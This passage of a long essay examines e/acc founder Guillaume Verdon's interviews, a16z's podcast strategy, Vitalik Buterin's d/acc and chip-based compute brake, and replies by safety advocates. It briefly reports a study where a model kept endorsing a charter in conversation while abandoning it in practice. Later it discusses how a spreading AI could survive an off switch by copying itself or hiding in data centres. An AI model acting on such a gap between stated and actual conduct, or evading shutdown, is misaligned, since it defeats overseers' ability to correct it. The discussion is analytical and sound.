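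The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were small, and they chose between two written options instead of acting. More recent work also suggests that training text influences a model less than these results imply. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter requiring the AI to share work fairly. The model then practised on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. Afterwards, when the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the practice assignments to favour the cheapest crew, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

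Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 finding by OpenAI researchers that such effects tend to disappear when models learn to reason. If 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens, gloomy essays about AI probably don't doom a model, and developers can't count on cheerful stories either.

Verdon is a small counterexample to the idea that dark stories lead to dark futures. When Greer asked for his favourite film, Verdon mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Greer pointed out that its AI "did not go very well". Verdon said the film had got him into science fiction.

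### Moment of Zen, American Optimist and Reason

Each of Verdon's earlier friendly interviews covered topics the others didn't. He and Bayeslord had faced a real debate on March 11, 2023, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023) had them on a panel with Nathan Labenz, host of the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. The outline lists 10 minutes of pushback against e/acc, then 18 minutes on the case for AI safety.

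It also lists a question that is central to Verdon's hopes for merging with machines. The panel asked whether people today are in the position of Neanderthals before modern humans arrived. No Neanderthals are left, even though they merged with their successors in the sense that most people outside Africa have roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA.

Labenz was on the panel again that December, days after *Forbes* revealed who Jezos was. The outline of Moment of Zen's *Who Is Beff Jezos?* has chapters on how the reporters identified Verdon and why journalists should get to decide who stays anonymous. The panel also discussed what e/acc is useful for and spent five minutes on Extropic's hardware. This time no chapter covers the case for safety, although one is titled "Decels and the rebellion". Labenz may have objected during the conversation, but the panel had met to hear Verdon's side of a story in which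 he was the injured party, not to argue about his ideas as it had in March.

In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Joe Lonsdale promised to discuss whether e/acc is compatible with religion and other ethical systems, and to present the best arguments against e/acc. He had only 36 minutes, and his site says that the movement "resonates with us". Religion is a good subject to raise with Verdon, who posts about a "thermodynamic god". A believer can easily accept that the universe favours growth, but will find it harder to accept that growth is what makes something good.

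Lonsdale's site also applies hyperstition to technology in general. According to the site, inspiring science fiction of 50 years ago preceded the space age, and more recent dystopias have soured people on progress. But the last astronauts to walk on the Moon returned in 1972, more than 50 years before the episode. Science fiction films of the early 1970s were also often bleak, including *Soylent Green*, in which the authorities feed people food made from human corpses.

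Reason gave the most time to politics when it interviewed Verdon in December 2024. The episode's outline includes 18 minutes on an AI arms race with China, and chapters on Trump's second term, whether AI will make humans irrelevant and how people might redesign government. The sources listed with the episode include "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Like Verdon, Aschenbrenner wants America to advance quickly, but he thinks it must guard its AI secrets from China and will eventually need a government-led project. This makes the essay difficult for Verdon, who considers openness essential.

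The episode's title is a question about whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American right to bear arms. Verdon returned to the idea on Manifold, calling for a right to own AI computing power so that no government or company could keep it all. He said not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, as long as the gap in computing power is smaller. But he also said whoever has far more capable AI can predict and dominate everyone else. By that reasoning, a right to own a few chips would offer little protection against someone who owns hundreds of thousands.

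### From no central control to a little

Verdon told Greer that his views on central control had "evolved". He used to want none, but now thinks some balance is important. He argued that because only a little information about a complex society can reach the people at the top, they should send only a few simple instructions back down. His model was the Federal Reserve, which he said makes one choice for the whole economy and leaves the rest to companies. "Maybe we can have some regulation for AI," he said.

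This is a change of principle, and his new position is more moderate than the title of one chapter in Reason's outline, "Why open source AI doesn't need regulation". But Verdon immediately added that none of the current proposals had the right scope, and that no regulation was best "until we figure out how this technology truly works". In practice, his position had hardly changed. On Manifold he didn't even repeat the support for legal liability that he had expressed to Fridman in 2023.

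Besides setting an interest rate, the Federal Reserve sends examiners into banks, tells the largest ones how much capital they must hold and tests whether they could survive a crisis. Similar supervision of AI would look a lot like the audits that Bengio and Hinton proposed. If Verdon wants a rule based on a single number, President Biden's executive order, which he opposed, already included one in its computing threshold.

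Greer did not ask about any of this. He praised Verdon's love of free speech, markets and innovation, and told him, "we need to make you an American."

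## Podcasts owned by an investor in AI

Three months before his interview with Hsu and Greer, Verdon spent 98 minutes debating Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin shares Verdon's enthusiasm for technology but thinks people should choose which kinds to speed up first. The debate appeared on a podcast owned by Andreessen's firm, a16z, and an executive there moderated it. The firm owns stakes in many AI companies and spends money on AI politics, so it has reasons to pick guests and questions that suit it. But it gave a well-informed critic of e/acc a long time to argue with the movement's founder.

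### Why an investment firm wants podcasts

a16z has run podcasts for more than a decade. It expanded them in April 2025 by buying Turpentine, Erik Torenberg's network of technology shows. Andreessen and Torenberg (2025), in *Introducing Erik Torenberg*, recalled that the firm had sometimes called itself "a media company that monetizes via investing". Torenberg discussed the sale on TBPN, a daily talk show about technology. According to TBPN Digest's *Erik Torenberg joins Andreessen Horowitz as GP to lead media strategy* (2025), he was sceptical of media companies that raise venture capital, but liked a16z's model of using shows to find investments.

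In that model, the most valuable listener is a founder who is choosing an investor. This gives a16z a reason to be gentle with guests that is unrelated to AI policy. A host who embarrasses one founder may put off the next, and a16z could then lose not just a guest, as Fridman might, but a share in a company that later becomes worth billions.

Torenberg is a general partner at a16z who makes investments and also runs the firm's marketing, according to its page *Erik Torenberg*. He was an early investor in Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles, and the recent episodes listed on his page include one about that company.

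By mid-2026 he was the main host of The a16z Show. a16z's episode notes also list Theo Jaffee and Sophia Puccini as interviewers on that show, and Sarah Wang as an interviewer on a separate one, AI + a16z. The firm's cryptocurrency team has its own podcast. In a June 2026 account of its media work, a16z reported a million podcast downloads a month, a million followers on X and a quarter of a million newsletter subscribers. It told founders that it could guarantee them an audience, and that it could keep sharing this reach "because no one can tell us no".

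In *What is New Media?*, Torenberg, Danco and colleagues (2025) compare the firm to Creative Artists Agency, which helped actors get around Hollywood's gatekeepers. The comparison is candid, because people don't expect an agent to ask a client hard questions in public.

Andreessen, Horowitz and Torenberg explained the strategy to their staff and released the recording in February 2026. The outline a16z published includes a chapter called "Long Form as the Ultimate Shield". Length protects a speaker from critics who quote one clumsy sentence out of context, but it also protects errors, such as Verdon's claim to Fridman about registering GPUs. In the June account, a16z also recommends a "one hour podcast, one minute clip" format, and most people who see only the clip won't hear any objection that came later.

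The firm also has political interests. It fought a California AI safety bill in 2024. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI and oppose those who don't. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was another main backer.

In April 2026, OpenAI also bought a podcast, TBPN, on which Torenberg had discussed his sale of Turpentine a year earlier. OpenAI promised that the hosts would keep their editorial independence. Torenberg, in *Joining a16z*, had promised only that Turpentine's shows would continue.

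a16z's purchase of Turpentine mattered for debate about AI because Turpentine's podcasts already covered that debate. Torenberg had hosted Verdon's 2023 argument with Nathan Labenz on *Moment of Zen*, and Labenz's own show, the *Cognitive Revolution*, belonged to the network. Labenz often interviews safety researchers, so the purchase brought a16z at least one host who takes their worries seriously.

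### What the disclosures cover

The Buterin debate aired on a show with the firm's name in its title. On the episode page for *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a16z crypto tells listeners not to treat the discussion as investment advice and refers them to a list of the firm's investments. The firm aired the debate again on its main show in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), with a much longer notice on the episode page. In it, a16z states that it is a registered investment adviser, that staff speak for themselves, and that it hasn't verified information supplied by companies it funds. It also says that when it invests in a cryptocurrency, it is "acting in its own financial interest" and not necessarily in the interest of other holders.

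This is useful to someone who might buy a digital token after hearing a podcast, but much less useful to someone deciding what to think about AI regulation. That person would want to know what the firm is lobbying for, and the notice doesn't mention politics. The list of investments also leaves out any whose issuer hasn't given permission to disclose them, so a listener can't use it to rule out a stake in a guest's company.

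### Buterin's alternative

Buterin introduced his view, which he named d/acc, in the essay "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. The most important of these is differential, which means speeding up some technologies more than others.

He agrees with e/acc that technology has made life far better and that delaying it does real harm. But he doesn't think the market will automatically develop the right things in the right order. His main example is the environment. Air in rich cities became cleaner and the ozone layer began to recover because people decided to fix them with laws as well as inventions. Solar power became cheap partly because governments paid for it when it was expensive.

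Buterin wants to apply the same deliberate effort to defence, favouring inventions that mostly help people protect themselves over those that mostly help attackers. He argues that protection also makes freedom easier, because people who are safe from their neighbours have less need of a strong ruler. He has contrasted island powers, which are protected by the sea and have tended to value trade and openness, with the Mongolian steppe, where anyone could attack and people had to conquer or be conquered.

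Britain is an awkward case for this theory. The sea protected its liberties at home, and its navy then helped it rule about a quarter of the world. A good defence can make attacking safer, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Each feared that the other might strike first if it could block retaliation. Buterin's best answer is that defences should be "decentralized", since a defence that everyone has doesn't favour an aggressor. That works well for vaccines and clean indoor air, but less well for expensive systems that only a few governments can build.

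Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) ended a one-day summit on d/acc that covered cryptographic security, defences against disease, physical resilience, decentralized AI, brain technology and longevity, and ways for the public to work out what is true. Markets supply many of these badly. A restaurant owner who installs an air filter that removes viruses also protects everyone the customers would have infected later, but those people don't pay for it.

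However, people can't always tell defensive technology from offensive technology. A program that finds security holes helps whoever runs it first, and some vaccine research shows how viruses become more dangerous. A funder can prefer air filters to virus experiments, but that doesn't solve the general problem. AI is the hardest technology to classify because people can use the same model for both defence and attack.

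### Why the shape of growth matters

Buterin's most important disagreement with Verdon is about what happens when one company gets slightly ahead. He explained it in 2024 to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit with a long-form podcast. If every AI grows exponentially, he said, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead grows. In his worst case, someone discovers a sudden leap, uses it to find all the other improvements first, and takes over.

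Suppose one company's AI is 10% more capable than its rival's. If both double in capability every year, the leader will still be 10% ahead after a decade. Now suppose that better AI speeds up research, so that an AI with twice the capability improves at twice the percentage rate. By the time the rival's AI is 10 times as capable as it was at the start, the leader's is 100 times as capable as it was, which makes it 11 times as capable as the rival's.

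Verdon told Fridman that he expected ordinary exponential growth. If he is right, then by Buterin's reasoning he can also expect open-source models to stay close to the leading ones. So here the two disagree less about values than about the empirical question of whether AI will speed up its own development enough to make growth faster than exponential.

Even ordinary exponential growth may not be enough for Verdon, because the ratios stay constant only if everyone grows at the same rate. If one company doubles its AI's capability every 10 months and another every 12 months, the first will double its advantage in five years. Copying narrows the gap, since it's cheaper to imitate an advance than to make it, but nobody knows in general which effect will be larger.

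Buterin also takes the danger from AI itself seriously. He has put his p(doom) at around 10%. In 2021 he gave cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which later organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI.

### A brake built into the chips

Buterin had also worked out how a slowdown might happen. In January 2025 he wrote that he would start with legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. His suggested next step, if that wasn't enough, was to give the world the ability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

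Every large AI computer would contain a security chip that stopped the computer unless it received digital signatures from three international bodies each week. The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so the three bodies could let all of them run or none of them, but couldn't shut down China's data centres and leave America's on.

This responds to Verdon's suspicion of secret cheating much better than an appeal for trust does, because a country would have to defeat a lock as well as break a promise. It also partly answers Hsu's argument about world government, since the signing bodies would have one enormous power but no say over which laboratory gets ahead.

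Because the design requires all three signatures for each machine, any one of the bodies could halt the industry by refusing to sign, and might use that threat to get something else it wants. Older computers without the chip would also keep working. The plan depends on there being only a few firms that make AI hardware. If Verdon's company, Extropic, succeeds in widening that group, the plan will need the cooperation of more manufacturers, including Extropic.

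### The debate with Verdon

a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) has a date of March 25. The moderators were Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of the firm's cryptocurrency arm, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, which makes software for AI agents. They weren't the only source of questions for Verdon, as a host usually is. Buterin was there to oppose him.

Before the discussion, a16z crypto summed up e/acc as the belief that progress is "the only path forward", and d/acc as the belief that people should accelerate carefully "or risk losing control". The summaries are fair to both sides.

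*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, an article from the cryptocurrency news site Coincu, mixes the exchange with general background but describes the main disagreement clearly. Buterin thinks a company or state with sole control of the most advanced AI would be as dangerous as one with a nuclear monopoly, and he wants to build systems that prevent such control. Verdon thinks broad, competitive progress will spread power faster than rules or technical designs can concentrate it. He also thinks slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous people get ahead.

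The episode's outline lists only topics and times, so it can't show whether anyone repeated an objection. The table therefore compares the men's positions, using their other statements too, and doesn't grade the challenges.

| Verdon's claim | Buterin's position | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is inevitable, and a civilization must grow or die | Progress is good, but people can choose which technologies come first | Only that growth is desirable |
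| Slowing AI down won't work, because rivals will carry on | A brake in the hardware could stop everyone at once | None on whether it is possible |
| Competition will keep AI from becoming a monopoly | It may fail if a small lead feeds on itself | Both fear a monopoly |
| Open-source AI and more varied hardware spread power | They do, and defensive technology must come with them | Substantial |

Buterin's opposition weakens Verdon's claim about inevitability more than his other claims. Fridman never examined Verdon's comparison of thermodynamics with gravity, but Buterin can answer it without disputing the physics. Solar panels and coal plants both capture energy, and a civilization would capture energy whether it developed vaccines before engineered viruses or after them. Thermodynamics doesn't determine which of these happens, so people have to decide.

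Verdon's case for variety is a better argument against steering, but it applies much more to bans than to prizes and grants. Paying for better air filters adds an experiment without stopping any others.

### Where the time went

According to the outline, the episode spends 21 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization (7:02 to 28:29) before a four-minute chapter called "The core disagreement". It spends eight minutes on whether to slow AI down (54:18 to 1:02:35), 18 on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own devices, and another 18 on autonomous agents, which are Walters's business. Cryptocurrency as a "trust layer" between humans and AI gets more than 14 minutes (1:21:07 to 1:35:37).

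The participants spent less than a tenth of the episode on the question that most divides e/acc from safety advocates. All of them had a professional interest in cryptocurrency or related subjects. Still, a cryptocurrency podcast can be expected to cover cryptocurrency, and the guests may have been happy to discuss it.

The case for the trust layer has some merit. Coincu describes how Buterin would use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, a company could prove that the model answering its customers is the same one that passed an audit, while keeping the model's weights secret. This would solve one difficulty with auditing, but it wouldn't show that the audit itself was good.

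Coincu also lists objections that it associates with e/acc. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and blockchain voting doesn't change that. Such votes can take weeks to attract enough participants, while AI changes from month to month. People usually vote in proportion to the tokens they own, so a rich AI company could buy control of the body meant to restrain it.

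These are strong objections to using blockchains to govern AI, but the one about chips also weakens Verdon's position. If only a few companies can afford to train the best models, competition won't spread power very far either. Coincu mentions the internet, which let almost anyone publish but left a few platforms in control of who gets read. Verdon again proposes to solve the problem with the kind of hardware he hopes to sell.

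### Episodes with no opponent

Lazzarin argues against pausing AI in another a16z episode, "The Case Against an AI Pause", where he talks to his colleague Theo Jaffee, one of the firm's regular interviewers. A moderator with a strong view can still run a fair debate, and it helps that Lazzarin has made his public. But he is an a16z executive who opposes a pause, and he moderates the firm's conversation with Buterin, who has designed one.

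In June 2026 the firm published *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), a conversation between Andreessen and Michael Malice, an anarchist writer and podcaster. According to its page, Andreessen traces many common fears of technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. This responds to people who are afraid of losing their jobs, but not to people who think AI might escape human control, since they don't doubt that it will create opportunities. Andreessen made a similar switch in his 2023 reply to Harbinger about the chess computer.

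The subjects on that page are automation, productivity, cybersecurity, growth and creativity. Unlike in the Buterin debate, nobody was there to object. The debate also had to include the possibility of losing control of AI, because that was part of what Buterin came to talk about. When Andreessen is the only guest, the subject comes up only if he or the host wants it to.

The firm also republishes interviews from other people's shows, such as *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), from the philosophy podcast *Hermitix*. According to the firm's summary, Andreessen explained the thermodynamic roots of e/acc, why people should think of AI as code, and how today's worries about AI resemble those about nuclear power. He was still making the point about code two years after Patel replied to it.

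### Does the owner change the questions?

There is good evidence that a16z is willing to host critics. It invited Buterin, who had given a fortune to an organization that campaigns for a pause, and later aired the debate again to a larger audience. In May he returned to the firm's site without Verdon. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discussed the risks of relying too much on AI and described "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

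Other guests have disagreed with the firm's outlook too. The episodes listed with a16z's *Balaji & Benedict Evans* (2026) include a conversation about AI and the media between Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at the firm who attacks the press, and Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist he has feuded with for years. Evans, an analyst who also used to work at a16z, has appeared as a guest and questioned how much of the excitement about AI will turn into profit. But doubts about profit don't lead to new laws, and an investor has good reason to want that question answered well.

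Choosing Buterin is also less brave than it first appears. He is a hero to much of the cryptocurrency industry, in which a16z has invested billions. He distrusts central authority, likes open-source software and calls himself a techno-optimist. Andreessen and accounts that warn about AI risk both shared his 2023 essay approvingly, which came up in his interview with 80,000 Hours. When he debates Verdon, the audience hears a choice between accelerating everything and accelerating some things first. That choice leaves out people who want licences for powerful models or a ban on building superintelligence.

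The owner probably influences the range of guests more than how the hosts treat them. It would be unfair to blame ownership for every unasked question. Fridman, who has no investment firm behind him, didn't ask about Extropic's interests either. Bari Weiss had taken money from Andreessen, yet she did more than Fridman to check Andreessen's story about the White House.

An interview with Alex Bores on The a16z Show would reveal more about a16z's tolerance for disagreement than another debate like Buterin's, between two men who both favor acceleration. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, sponsored a law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future, which a16z helps fund, made him its first target.

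## How safety advocates replied

Safety advocates usually replied to Verdon and Andreessen outside the shows that had interviewed the two men. Some wrote essays, as Patel did a week after Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World". Others took part in moderated debates with Verdon. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira, who puts his p(doom) at about 50% by 2050, started a podcast devoted to the argument.

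### Mowshowitz's essay

*Forbes* identified Verdon as Beff Jezos on December 1, 2023. Within a week Zvi Mowshowitz published "Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists", intended as a reference for whenever Jezos came up again. He first defended Verdon, arguing that it is wrong to unmask an anonymous writer even if you believe the writer's policies will probably kill you and everyone you love.

Mowshowitz mainly charged that Jezos supports actions that Jezos himself thinks would probably kill everyone, and that Jezos thinks this would be good. He based this on Jezos's own statements and was fairly confident Jezos would stand by them. He didn't extend the charge to the whole movement, since surveys suggested that only about 15% of people who used the e/acc label shared this view. He also reproduced a note by Yudkowsky, who doubted that he and Jezos had anything to debate because they seemed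 to predict the same outcome and disagree only about whether it was terrible.

The rest of Mowshowitz's essay is about e/acc's behaviour. The writer Mike Solana had called it just a funny, pro-technology meme, and Mowshowitz replied that memes don't write manifestos or declare people enemies. He compared e/acc to Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games, because it seemed to have chosen its positions by reversing those of effective altruism. He also thought "decel" was a foolish insult, since most of the people it was aimed at supported nuclear power and nearly every other new technology. He urged moderate members to drop the e/acc label and state their own views. He expected another label to replace it within a year, but Verdon was still giving interviews about e/acc in 2026.

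Several commenters thought Mowshowitz had misread his subject. One said that a tweet he relied on implied some kind of transhumanism, not necessarily extinction. Another pasted in parts of the manifesto and complained that Mowshowitz had spent too long on what Yudkowsky thinks Jezos thinks. The pasted parts include "No need to worry about creating 'zombie' forms of higher intelligence", on the grounds that minds without consciousness will lose out to conscious ones. A third passed on a friend's view that e/acc amounts to "alignment by default". On this view, accelerationists don't expect AI to kill everyone because they trust markets, and markets would lose enormously if humanity died.

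This objection matters because someone who welcomes extinction needs a different answer from someone who thinks markets will prevent it. Verdon's remarks to Fridman three weeks later fit the commenters' reading better, because they aren't those of someone who thinks his plan will probably kill everyone. He said that people would most likely augment themselves with AI, and that human tyrants were a more likely danger than an AI takeover.

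But as another commenter pointed out, the manifesto gives no evidence that conscious minds have an advantage. Even if they do, it doesn't help people to be replaced by conscious successors. Mowshowitz was right that human survival isn't Verdon's ultimate goal, but he had less support for his claim that Verdon expects extinction.

The comments also suggest that Yudkowsky gave up on debate too soon, because at least one disagreement was about facts, which people can argue about. One commenter quoted a prediction that AIs of almost any design will care about other minds for their own sake, and wrote that, with caveats, "this is pretty much what I actually believe". The commenter was rejecting the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent mind can pursue almost any goal.

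### No claim-by-claim reply to Fridman's interview

Mowshowitz's essay predates the Fridman interview, and no safety advocate appears to have published a claim-by-claim reply to the episode. Mowshowitz was the obvious person to write one, because his weekly roundup of AI news has a section on podcasts. His *AI #45* came out in the first week of January 2024, days after the interview, but its podcast section covers only a conversation with the robotics researcher Eric Jang, mostly about AI girlfriends.

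A few sentences quoting the executive order would have corrected Verdon's claim about registering GPUs, but somebody had to listen for more than two hours to reach the claim. Zvi Mowshowitz may also have felt that he had already dealt with Verdon. In *AI #41* (2023), he had described his own essay as "skippable if not relevant to your interests".

### The debate with Connor Leahy

Five weeks after the Fridman interview, Verdon debated Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, for nearly three hours. Verdon had turned down Patel's offer to stream a debate live without a moderator, and according to Mowshowitz he had earlier backed out of a debate with Hendrycks.

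In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), an opponent used the time differently from Fridman. The outline lists a ten-minute chapter called "Is vs ought", about the step from what is likely to what is good, which Fridman never examined closely. Another chapter, nearly ten minutes long, is about open-source designs for the F-16, an American fighter jet.

The F-16 is a useful test of Verdon's belief that openness spreads power safely. If he thinks everyone should have the jet's designs, he has to explain why that wouldn't help the worst governments most. If he doesn't, he accepts that some technologies are too dangerous to publish, and the question becomes whether advanced AI is one of them. AI is in one way the harder case for him, because a country with F-16 blueprints still needs factories, special materials and years of practice to build a jet,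 while someone who downloads a model has the finished product.

Leahy's questions got at least one concession from Verdon. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* is a running commentary by a listener who thinks AI is nowhere near dangerous yet and feels somewhat closer to e/acc. It calls the first hour "insufferable", complaining that Verdon evaded Leahy's fairly direct questions for no good reason before finally agreeing that it's possible some technologies should be banned. The concession is small, but it contradicts the idea that acceleration is always right, and Fridman's gentler questions hadn't produced it.

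For *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* (2024), Mowshowitz took extensive notes with timestamps and responded to each point. The Fridman interview never got such a detailed response. Mowshowitz thought Verdon kept making a modest claim and then switching to a much stronger one, often going back and forth several times. Both debaters called this "bait and switch". Mowshowitz also noticed that Verdon briefly admitted to valuing things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. If so, energy can only be a rough guide to how well civilization is doing.

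The notes are fairer than the December essay. Mowshowitz found that he, Leahy and Verdon saw the world in remarkably similar ways, though they differed on points that change what people should do. He wrote that Verdon asked Leahy some excellent questions, many of which lack good answers. He described three versions of Jezos: a reasonable one he could happily work with, a looser one who overstated his case, and an abusive one who appeared on Twitter but not in the debate.

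Leahy had said that society must limit competition, and had referred to the force a state uses to uphold its laws. Verdon later presented this on Twitter as a call for violence. Mowshowitz thought the accusation was obvious nonsense, although he called Leahy's wording a tactical mistake. Verdon's posts alone would have given readers a false idea of what Leahy had argued.

Mowshowitz was glad to have written such a detailed reply once, but added, "I see no need to ever do it again." An interviewer can record three hours of conversation in an afternoon, while a critic has to listen to all of it, check the facts and write an answer that few people will have time to read.

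### The 2023 debate on X

Shapira had argued with Verdon even earlier, in a live audio room on X in September 2023, where Bayeslord and other accelerationists also took part. Nine months later he started his show, *Doom Debates*, partly because that evening had convinced him that debating AI doom was his calling. He did not release the recording until December 30, 2025. *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025) runs nearly four hours, and two of its chapters cover questions that Verdon's hosts mostly did not raise.

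The first, "Galactic Resources vs. Human Extermination", lasts almost 19 minutes, about as long as Fridman spent asking Verdon whether AI might kill or rule people. Accelerationists often argue that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to fight humans for the Earth, because nearly all the energy in the universe is elsewhere. The manifesto says that "most free energy lies outwards".

An AI expanding into space would start from Earth. If it reached Type II on the Kardashev scale, Verdon's favourite, it would be using all of the Sun's output, including the sunlight that keeps people alive. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could spare that light and lose almost nothing. Even slight concern for people would be enough to make it do so, but it would need at least that much, and safety advocates doubt that it would have it. When Fridman asked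 Verdon about the Kardashev scale, his question was about progress, not about what would happen to people on Earth.

"The Difficulty of the Off Button" runs for more than 21 minutes. Verdon's comparison of AI to tame wolves assumes that people can get rid of a dangerous one, but an AI that had copied itself to other computers would survive if someone switched off the first computer. Fridman never asked him how people would remove an AI that had spread.

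A related chapter, on a "10-Megabyte AI Virus", suggests the best reply available to accelerationists. The largest version of Llama 2, a leading open model of 2023, took up about 140 gigabytes, 14,000 times as much space. A program that size can't be copied to a home computer and run there without being noticed. This is reassuring about the models of 2023, but it doesn't rule out an AI that hides in large data centres, where files of that size are common.

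### How Shapira questions a guest

Shapira repeats a hard question until he gets a definite answer, while most hosts accept the first answer or ask once more and move on. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* (2026), he interviewed an accelerationist who goes by Lumpenspace and cares more about intelligence and evolution than about Verdon's thermodynamics.

Lumpenspace said his p(doom) depends on what doom means. He put the chance of a universe with nothing of value in it close to zero, and the chance of one without biological humans at perhaps 30%. When Shapira asked whether that meant by 2050, Lumpenspace thought that was too soon, and said humans would be "superseded" rather than eliminated. Shapira asked for a rough year, and Lumpenspace had no idea, but when asked whether he meant a thousand years or a couple of decades, he settled on two generations at most.

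Verdon had told Fridman that the future is too chaotic for such estimates. He too might have answered if a host had asked him to choose between a decade and a thousand years, because people who can't give a number can often still choose between two. Mowshowitz and his commenters argued about whether Verdon accepts human extinction. An interviewer could have settled much of this by asking Verdon separately about two kinds of doom, a dead universe and one full of machines.

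Shapira then asked whether it would be fine for AI to kill everyone in a gruesome way, as long as it had a morality of its own. He said he was open to non-human descendants himself, but thought people like Lumpenspace would end up approving of whatever conquered everything. Lumpenspace answered that our distant ancestors would have been horrified by a modern city, and that he is very glad they didn't manage to "align" us to their wishes. Shapira suggested that we would find the future bad and it would still be fine, and Lumpenspace replied, "I do think it's fine." On Manifold, Hsu had tried twice to get Verdon to say what he tells people who can't accept humanity's disappearance, but never got such a clear reply.

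Shapira's own arguments were less impressive. He guessed that at least 20% of all the people who have ever lived would approve of modern life on the whole if somebody described it to them fully. He had no evidence for the figure, and Lumpenspace raised a more serious objection. Safety advocates usually say that a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above ants, so Lumpenspace asked why Shapira compared us with people from 5,000 years ago and not with creatures from a million years ago.

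Shapira replied that humans have crossed a threshold, because they can reason about the distant future and a rat can't. Lumpenspace called it "an incredible coincidence" that the important threshold lies just where we are. He added that if it is the important one, a superintelligence can't be so far above us. Shapira answered that two minds can both be able to reason about anything while one is far better at it. That is plausible, since any computer can in principle run any program, but some are a million times faster. Still, his answer weakens the comparison with ants, and an audience could learn something from seeing a safety advocate have to defend that comparison.

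### "Too chicken"

Shapira describes the 2023 recording as the only time Verdon wasn't "too chicken to debate me". In his June 2026 interview with Manifold, Verdon said he was happy to debate anyone one-on-one. Both statements are too strong. Verdon doesn't seem to avoid critics in general, since he has debated Leahy, Labenz and Buterin, and after the Leahy debate he invited Yudkowsky to be next. But he turned down Patel and, if Shapira's complaint is accurate, has avoided Shapira too, so "anyone" isn't literally true.

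Verdon may also have ordinary reasons to avoid Shapira, who mocks him in public and has criticized his company. In October 2025 Extropic launched its first hardware, along with a paper estimating that its design could match a graphics processor on a simple image test with about 10,000 times less energy. Shapira attacked the launch. There were good reasons to be sceptical, because the figure was a projection and the test used tiny pictures of clothes, a much simpler task than those a leading AI model handles.

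Criticism of Extropic is relevant to Verdon's hope of spreading AI power with new hardware, which depends on the chips working for large models. But it doesn't answer his case for acceleration. If the chips fail, AI is no more dangerous than before, and if they work as he hopes, powerful AI will become much cheaper to run, which should worry Shapira more.

### Who heard the replies

Fridman's YouTube channel had more than three million subscribers when he interviewed Verdon in December 2023. In early January 2026, a few days after the old debate with Verdon came out, the Apple Podcasts page for *Doom Debates* showed 14 ratings. Subscribers and ratings measure different things, and few listeners rate a show, but that can't explain such a large gap.

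Viewing time is a better comparison. According to the outline of Shapira's appearance on another podcast, the *Bayesian Conspiracy*, *Doom Debates* had 30,000 watch hours. The Fridman interview would match that total if about 10,500 people, roughly one in 300 of his subscribers at the time, watched it to the end. Shapira has worked hard for his smaller audience, and *Doom Debates* listed 167 episodes by June 2026. That same month, the firm a16z reported a million monthly podcast downloads.

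The show's name may limit its reach. In *AI #45*, Mowshowitz endorsed advice from the AI researcher Andrew Critch that people who warn of doom should refuse the "doomer" label and make opponents name the claims they dispute. Shapira instead put the word in his title. That makes the subject clear and probably attracts people who are already worried, but someone who has just heard Verdon describe "doomers" as neurotic has little reason to click on the show.

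Even a popular reply may not reach the people who heard the original interview. Podcast apps deliver new episodes of the shows a person already follows, so a Fridman listener gets no notice when somebody answers last month's guest on another channel. Listeners may also have forgotten the interview by the time a reply appears. Somebody who heard Verdon on Fridman's show in 2023 and came across Shapira's recording in 2026 would have to remember what Verdon had said to see which parts it answered.

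Some replies have got around this by reaching other people's audiences. Labenz rebroadcast Shapira on his own show, the *Cognitive Revolution*, in *roon's Heroic Duty*, so his listeners heard a debate with roon, an influential anonymous account, without having to look for it. Shapira has also moderated a debate on banning superintelligence between Dean Ball and the physicist Max Tegmark, who each have followers Shapira's show might not otherwise reach. When both sides appear in one recording, as they did on *Moment of Zen* in March 2023, anyone who hears the claim also has the reply in the same file.

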